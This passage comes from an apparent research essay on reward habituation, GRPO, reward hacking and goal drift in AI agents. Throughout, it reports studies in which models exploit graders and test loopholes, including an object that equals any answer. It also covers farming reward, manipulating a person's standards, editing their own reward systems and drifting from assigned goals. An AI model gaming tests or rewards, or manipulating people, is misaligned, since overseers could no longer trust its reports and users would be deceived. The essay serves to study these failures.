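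That result did not hold in a stricter test. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two sizes of Qwen3 only on MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
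| Liang and colleagues' method | 30.91 | 36.79 |
| GRPO with three imaginary failures per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong answers per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

On AIME25, the larger model scored only 10.73% with Liang and colleagues' method and 27.40% with GRPO, nearly the reverse of the original finding. This is probably partly due to the training data. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% on MATH before training in Liang and colleagues' tests, so their full training set must have contained many problems that it sometimes failed. The evaluations also differ, since the untrained model scored 21.5% on AIME25 in one paper and 13.13% in the other.

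Plain GRPO learned something from solved problems, which is surprising, but a model that solves a problem eight times out of eight may not always solve it. A problem with a true success rate of 95% passes that filter two times in three. When the model later fails it once in a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives that failure an advantage of −2.65, so a few rare failures can have considerable influence.

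The last two rows of the table help show what the model learns from. Yang and colleagues make the imaginary failures by adding zeros to the list of rewards without adding any answers. Every real answer then gets an advantage of 0.61, so training reinforces whatever the model already does. In the last row, they ask the model to write two incorrect solutions. The six correct answers get a similar advantage, 0.58, but training also makes the incorrect solutions less likely. For the larger model, the imaginary failures removed nearly all of GRPO's benefit, while the real ones added about 2.5 points to it.

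A stronger signal doesn't always help. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that learns when to intervene and when to stay silent. Reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully improved the model, and a further experiment that increased the usable signal didn't either.

### Is the group mean a form of habituation?

GRPO resembles habituation in that the same correct answer gets a smaller advantage as the model improves and the group mean rises. But the mean is a baseline in the learner, not part of the reward, so by the earlier theorem it does not change the direction of the average update.

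Training therefore doesn't push the model away from a solution it has learned. The update is zero, and if the model later starts to fail, the failures restore the signal and push it back toward the solution. This is closer to the vanishing prediction error in the warm room, where learning stopped but the reward was still 1 at every step.

The model also gains nothing by doing badly first so that it can improve later. If it failed half of its attempts, the advantage of a correct answer would rise from 0 to 1, but each wrong answer would get −1, and training would make failures less likely. GRPO also recomputes the mean for each group, so an answer gets credit for being better than the others in its group, not for being better than the model's earlier answers. GRPO therefore doesn't train the model to prefer improvement, even though its training signal depends entirely on comparison.

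The theorem doesn't cover the division by the spread, which changes the trade-off between problems. This division makes training favour reliability on nearly solved problems and progress on nearly hopeless ones, but not change for its own sake.

### Do caps prevent reward hacking or delay it?

Fu and colleagues claim only that PAR delays the onset of reward hacking and makes it easier to stop training in time. That caution seems right, because the sigmoid flattens gradually. At a reward of 0.8, where the reward model's estimates begin to lose their meaning, the slope is still 64% of its maximum, so the language model still gains by pushing the score higher. PAR also barely improved the best win rate reached during training, so a developer who stopped an ordinary run at the right moment would have done almost as well.

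In further tests with PPO, Fu and colleagues used GPT-5-nano as the judge and trained on a different set of conversations. Without PAR, three of the four models got worse after an initial improvement, and one model's win rate fell to zero. With PAR, all three stayed stable. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, showed no reward hacking with or without PAR. Two of the researchers rated 200 of the comparisons and agreed with the judge on about three quarters of them.

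PAR helped much less with GRPO. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 without it and ended near 0.62 with it, while the reward kept rising in both cases. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR works mainly by steadying the learner's value estimates, which GRPO doesn't use. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If two answers score 5 and 8 above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 3 to 0.006. But in a group of two, GRPO turns either gap into advantages of −1 and +1, so the learner prefers the higher-scoring answer as strongly as it would without the sigmoid.

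GRPO limits the effect of extreme rewards. In a group of eight responses, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however high the score. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, found that this limit did not stop the model from exploiting the reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by GRPO on an ordinary reward model, and its win rate peaked early and then fell to 41.92% by the third pass through the data. They point out that a higher score still means a higher advantage within the group, so training always favors responses that exploit the reward model.

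Their alternative scores answers on three dimensions and normalises each one separately, so an answer gains little by excelling on one and failing on the others. It also reduces the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate. It reached 56.51%. Without the reweighting, results got worse in longer training, and by the fifth pass the gap between the two versions was 8.65 points.

Right-or-wrong rewards always have a maximum, but models exploit them too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit the program that graded it, and did so in 49.8% of its answers when tested with the same kind of system prompt as in training. As with the capped sensor signal earlier, the cap helps only if honest work already earns the maximum. A model that honestly solves half its problems can still double its reward by cheating on the rest.

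*The Persona Hierarchy Model* also tested a stronger penalty for changing the model's behaviour. This suppressed the exploit, but largely by preventing useful learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, PPR, suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how training can change the model instead of changing the reward. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they discard the part of each update that points elsewhere. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps, and after two passes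 through the data its true reward, measured without the loophole, was 0.00. When updates were restricted to five directions, the true reward was 0.529.

Deng and colleagues also call the study preliminary and describe their method as delaying the exploit. With five or ten directions, the model avoided the loophole for about 200 steps. Judging by the batch sizes, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the 0.529 figure probably comes from just before the exploit appeared. With a single direction, the model had not reached the same stage after 400 steps.

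Baldo and colleagues leave the reward model's score uncapped and add penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model checks 32 answers for habits that seem to raise the score. It can add one penalty at a time, each subtracting 0.5 from any answer that shows the habit. In creative-writing training without penalties, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". In counselling training, about 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay".

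On an external test of counselling quality, the model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and still slipped to 3.80. The method also can't act until a habit has appeared, so "Okay" spread as quickly as it did without penalties until a penalty covered it.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons that marked the discovered habits as worse and trained a new reward model on them. A language model trained on the new scores again improved at first and then declined, and most of the habits it exploited were new.

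## Whether a habituating reward changes what a trained agent pursues

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a habituating reward changes a trained agent's goals. In theory it needn't, because an agent may stop seeking something when the reward has faded, when it has had enough, or when its estimates are out of date, all without adopting a new goal. Language models do drift from assigned goals during long tasks, but their weights are fixed and they receive no reward during those tasks, so habituation can't be the cause.

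### Agents that learn, agents that don't, and agents with needs

An agent that keeps learning while its reward habituates can seem to lose interest in its goal. Suppose an agent has settled in a warm room (level 1) and can't observe its reference point. It estimates the value of staying at 9 and the value of moving to a mild room (level 0.5) at 4, though it formed the second estimate long ago. The reward for staying has faded to 0, so with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for staying falls by 0.1% per step. After about 810 steps it drops below 4, and the agent moves. The mild room gives a reward of −0.5 because the reference point is still near 1. The agent then starts to correct its mistake. Staying was the better policy throughout, and an agent that could observe its reference point could have learned this.

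Other agents are designed to leave. For example, Dubey and colleagues' comparison agents leave a food site when it is empty, and Gershman's agents leave a goal once they have mastered it.

A trained agent's goal itself changes only when something acts on it, such as further training on a different reward. Habituation could make this change easier, because a competing reward that doesn't habituate can outweigh one that has faded.

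If an agent's weights are fixed and it receives no reward, there is no reward left to habituate, but its behaviour can still surprise the designer. The rules "heat for two steps, then hold" and "heat whenever the level is below 1" produce the same behaviour in a training room that always starts cold. If someone later opens a window and the room cools, only the second rule restarts the heating. An agent following the first rule hasn't drifted, because it never had the second. An agent with fixed weights can drift only if it retains information from earlier steps, such as a memory or a growing record of its own actions.

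An agent with a fixed policy may also observe its own needs. If it has learned to seek food when hungry and stop when fed, its behaviour will change throughout the day even though its policy does not. To distinguish these changes in appetite from drift in the policy, the designer can restore the earlier level of need and surroundings and check whether the earlier behaviour returns.

Under linear habituation, the starting reference point only adds a constant to the return, so the best policy ignores it even when the agent can observe it. If the agent keeps the room warm when the reference point is 0.2 and lets it cool when the reference point is 0.9, then either training didn't find the best policy or the reward wasn't linear.

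### Four routes to a different goal

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes four ways an agent's effective goals can change. In *motivation drift*, the agent comes to value something new, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In *representation drift*, the agent's understanding of the world changes, which gives its goals a new meaning, as when someone decides that cows count as pets and deserve the same protection. In *motivation hacking*, the agent deliberately edits its own reward system. In *representation hacking*, it alters its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. For example, an agent that values rabbits might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

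Preventing one kind of goal change can make another worse. Motivation drift happens because things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to pursue money. A designer could prevent it by hard-wiring the agent's goals, but the agent would still learn, and its interpretation of those goals could shift. An agent built to maximise diamonds may misapply its definition of a diamond once it learns about quarks. Values that spread by association give some protection against such shifts. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor, because helping has become valuable in its own right.

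However, an agent with such a human-like reward system is more prone to motivation hacking. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that offers lasting ecstasy with no harm to health. People who judge the offer by their current goals would refuse it, since accepting would make them stop pursuing those goals, while people who add up their future rewards would accept. A designer could make an agent judge every plan by its current goals, but the agent would then have to predict each plan's consequences in detail, which takes far more computation than relying on learned values. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which learned values guide the agent's thinking and full predictions guide its actions, though this wouldn't prevent representation hacking.

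Motivation drift suggests one way that rewarding change could matter. Here are the values of three starting levels in the original room, for an agent that heats at once and then holds (γ = 0.99).

| Level now | Value under state reward | Value under change reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The two rewards favour the same actions. But under the change reward, a cold room with a working heater has the highest value, because all the gains are still to come. If an agent came to pursue whatever it had learned to value, and ignored the loss involved in getting there, it would seek out warm rooms under the state reward and cold rooms to heat under the change reward. This is speculation, but a designer could test it.

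### Changing the person who gives the reward

The reward may come from a person whose standards the agent can influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process to cover this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable θ for everything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function.

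In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but after the first exposure he becomes a believer and rates them at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets a higher total by converting him over three or more steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

A heating system could exploit someone's standard of comfort in the same way. Suppose the room's warmth can't exceed 0.8, the person's standard is also 0.8, and the reward is the room's warmth minus that standard. Keeping the room at 0.8 gives a reward of 0. If the system uses one step to persuade the person that 0.3 is normal, it annoys them and scores −1, but the next step scores 0.5 with the room still at 0.8.

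| How the person's standard behaves afterwards | Return from persuading | Return from not persuading |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.3 | 48.5 | 0 |
| It moves a tenth of the way back towards 0.8 at each step | 3.5 | 0 |
| The system still uses the original standard of 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

Habituation shrinks the benefit of persuasion by the usual factor κ, from 49.5 to 4.5 before subtracting the cost, but doesn't remove it. It also rewards the system for repeating the persuasion each time the standard recovers.

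Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases, a system with a long enough horizon will have an incentive to influence the person. These cases have two reward functions and an irreversible switch between them, and the average reward after the switch must exceed the best average without it. Shortening the horizon isn't a reliable remedy. Clickbait, for instance, earns clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a shorter horizon gives the system more reason to use it.

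They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving that development |
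| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Still permits immediate influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | The designer may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

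Sticking to the person's initial judgement can fail badly, even though it seems the safe choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. A system that follows his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues leave open what counts as a change in the reward function, though they think satiation generally shouldn't count. Someone who turns down a second breakfast because they're full hasn't changed their preferences. Habituation seems harder to classify, because a person whose standard of comfort has risen may believe that the new standard is right. A designer can add θ to the state and treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning, but still has to decide which version of the person's preferences the system should satisfy.

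### The argument from appetites

Some writers on AI safety are encouraged by how easily animals change what they pursue. A few groups of cells in the hypothalamus track the body's energy and increase or decrease the animal's search for food. The animal doesn't have to relearn anything, its behaviour stays coherent, and it rarely resists. Insects have appetites too, so the mechanism can't need an elaborate brain. If such a simple controller can steer a complex learner, designers should be able to build agents whose goals they can safely adjust from outside.

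One way to build such an agent is to keep a separate value estimate for each kind of reward. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their values. Suppose going left is worth 8 in food and 2 in water, and going right is worth 1 in food and 6 in water. A hungry animal that gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2 scores left at 8.4 and right at 2.2. If it becomes thirsty and the weights swap, left scores 3.6 and right scores 6.2, so it goes right without any new learning. These sums assume that the animal returns to its old policy after this choice, so it may not be the best choice available.

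Critics reply that ordinary learning is enough if the agent can observe its internal state. A gambler who faces three slot machines with changing odds will do badly for a while after each change, unless a light shows which odds apply. Hunger can serve as the same kind of signal, and an agent that observes its hunger will gradually learn to seek food when it is hungry.

That explanation works only if the animal has experienced the state before. In experiments by Berridge and others, animals that had avoided very salty water sought it out as soon as the experimenters made them short of salt, a condition they had never been in. Planning could explain this, since an animal that anticipates the taste of salt can evaluate that taste given its current shortage. Separate value estimates could also explain it, if the shortage raised the weight on salt without any learning. The experiments don't seem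 to show which explanation is right.

For safety, the more worrying reply is that people might remove these loops if they could, since many would presumably welcome a pleasure that never wore off. Appetites control animals that mostly can't change them, and the evidence is much less encouraging for agents that can. Metoyer's agents almost never learned their task once they had an action that reset their needs. I think the argument is good evidence that adjustable goals are possible, but not that they would stay adjustable in an agent able to modify itself.

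### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that varies how fast a reward habituates, or swaps a state reward for a change reward, and then measures what the trained agents pursue. Metoyer's experiments come closest because they vary how fast needs regrow and the penalty for a reset. But they measure solved tasks and farmed rewards, not which of several goals an agent would choose in a new situation.

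A direct test could train three copies of the same agent. One would get the state reward, another the change reward multiplied by 100, and the third a habituating reward multiplied by 10.9 (for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99), so that all three had equally strong incentives. Once all of them reliably kept the room warm, the designer would fix their weights and offer each a choice between a warm room and a cold one with a heater, or between a warm room and a high thermometer reading. Differences that recurred over enough training runs would be evidence that the form of the reward had affected the agents' goals.

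### When the reward for cheating stops

The closest evidence from language models concerns a reward that disappears rather than fades. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with GRPO. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, but the tests had three loopholes. One let the model submit an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. A complete set of tests, which the model didn't train on, measured whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while exploits rose to about 65% of answers.

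During training, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model whether given programs were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and why. By their threshold, the model could assess correctness by about step 27, predict the test results by step 47 and explain the loopholes by step 103. Sustained exploitation began only around step 164. They call this combination *proxy reward internalization* and score it by how often the model shows all three abilities on a fixed set of exploits.

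At about step 180, they copied the model and continued training with different rewards. When the complete tests supplied the reward, exploits fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. The internalization score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to develop from the start of training.

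Removing the reward for an exploit can therefore suppress it without erasing what the model has learned. Beigi and colleagues measured an ability, not a goal, so their result doesn't show that the model was pursuing reward all along. A simpler explanation for the exploit's quick return is that the model still produced it occasionally. At an exploit rate of 3%, a group of eight answers has a 22% chance of containing at least one exploit, so training can reinforce it as soon as the reward comes back, whereas a model that has never produced the exploit has to find it first.

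Another of the copies, trained with random rewards, could have helped separate these explanations. Its internalization score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps, but it still gave exploit-like answers at a rate of 4–7%. If exploitation had returned just as quickly in this copy, the remaining exploits would probably have been the cause. Beigi and colleagues do not report testing whether it did.

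There is some evidence that the knowledge matters. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's internal activations cut exploits by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy (0.61 to 0.59). After two loopholes were closed, the model moved to the third, but continued training on that loophole could explain the move without any general aim of passing tests. Versions of the model with higher internalization scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, but both measures rose during training, so the link may not be causal.

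A model can also farm reward without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5-mini stopped going round a racetrack and stepped on and off the same square to collect its reward. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between the reward they received and the hidden measure of what the designer wanted.

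### Goal drift over long tasks

Most measurements of goal drift come from language models with fixed weights. These models get no reward during the task, so drift has to come from their *context*, the accumulated text that a model reads before each action.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as reducing emissions, while news articles and emails pushed the model towards a competing one, such as profit. The main drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in line with the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

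All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions plainly stated profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably. The models had more trouble returning to the goal of reducing emissions after temporarily pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Models were also more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones.

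To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated one fragment of text. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, this kind of drift is close to the opposite of habituation, because repetition makes the old behaviour harder to stop.

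Newer models resist pressure better but can inherit another model's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with several models from 2025, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. Some others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, which may be poor execution rather than a change of goal. Unclear instructions also contributed. GPT-5-mini recovered fully after a takeover once it was told explicitly that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve the goal.

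Some apparent drift may be a return to values that the model already had. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and an instruction to favour one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. When the instruction put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It rarely broke the reverse instruction. Its training had probably already favoured security, and the comments may have gradually led it to act on that preference. The other two models mostly kept to both instructions in this test.

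Agents can also stop too early without changing their goal. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have collected a required number of valid items. Claude Code and Codex completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only 3 of 9 per condition when the target was 100. Poor record-keeping probably explains some of these failures, which could be mistaken for satiation. In separate comparisons, a controller that kept track of progress succeeded 69–78% of the time and eliminated duplicate submissions.

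*Drift* has no standard measure yet. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several early proposals and calls distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation an open problem. Menon and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they rewrote a model's instructions partway through a task without announcing the change in a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the original goal. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the current instructions set a different goal, but the same behaviour would have counted as perfect persistence if the instructions hadn't changed.
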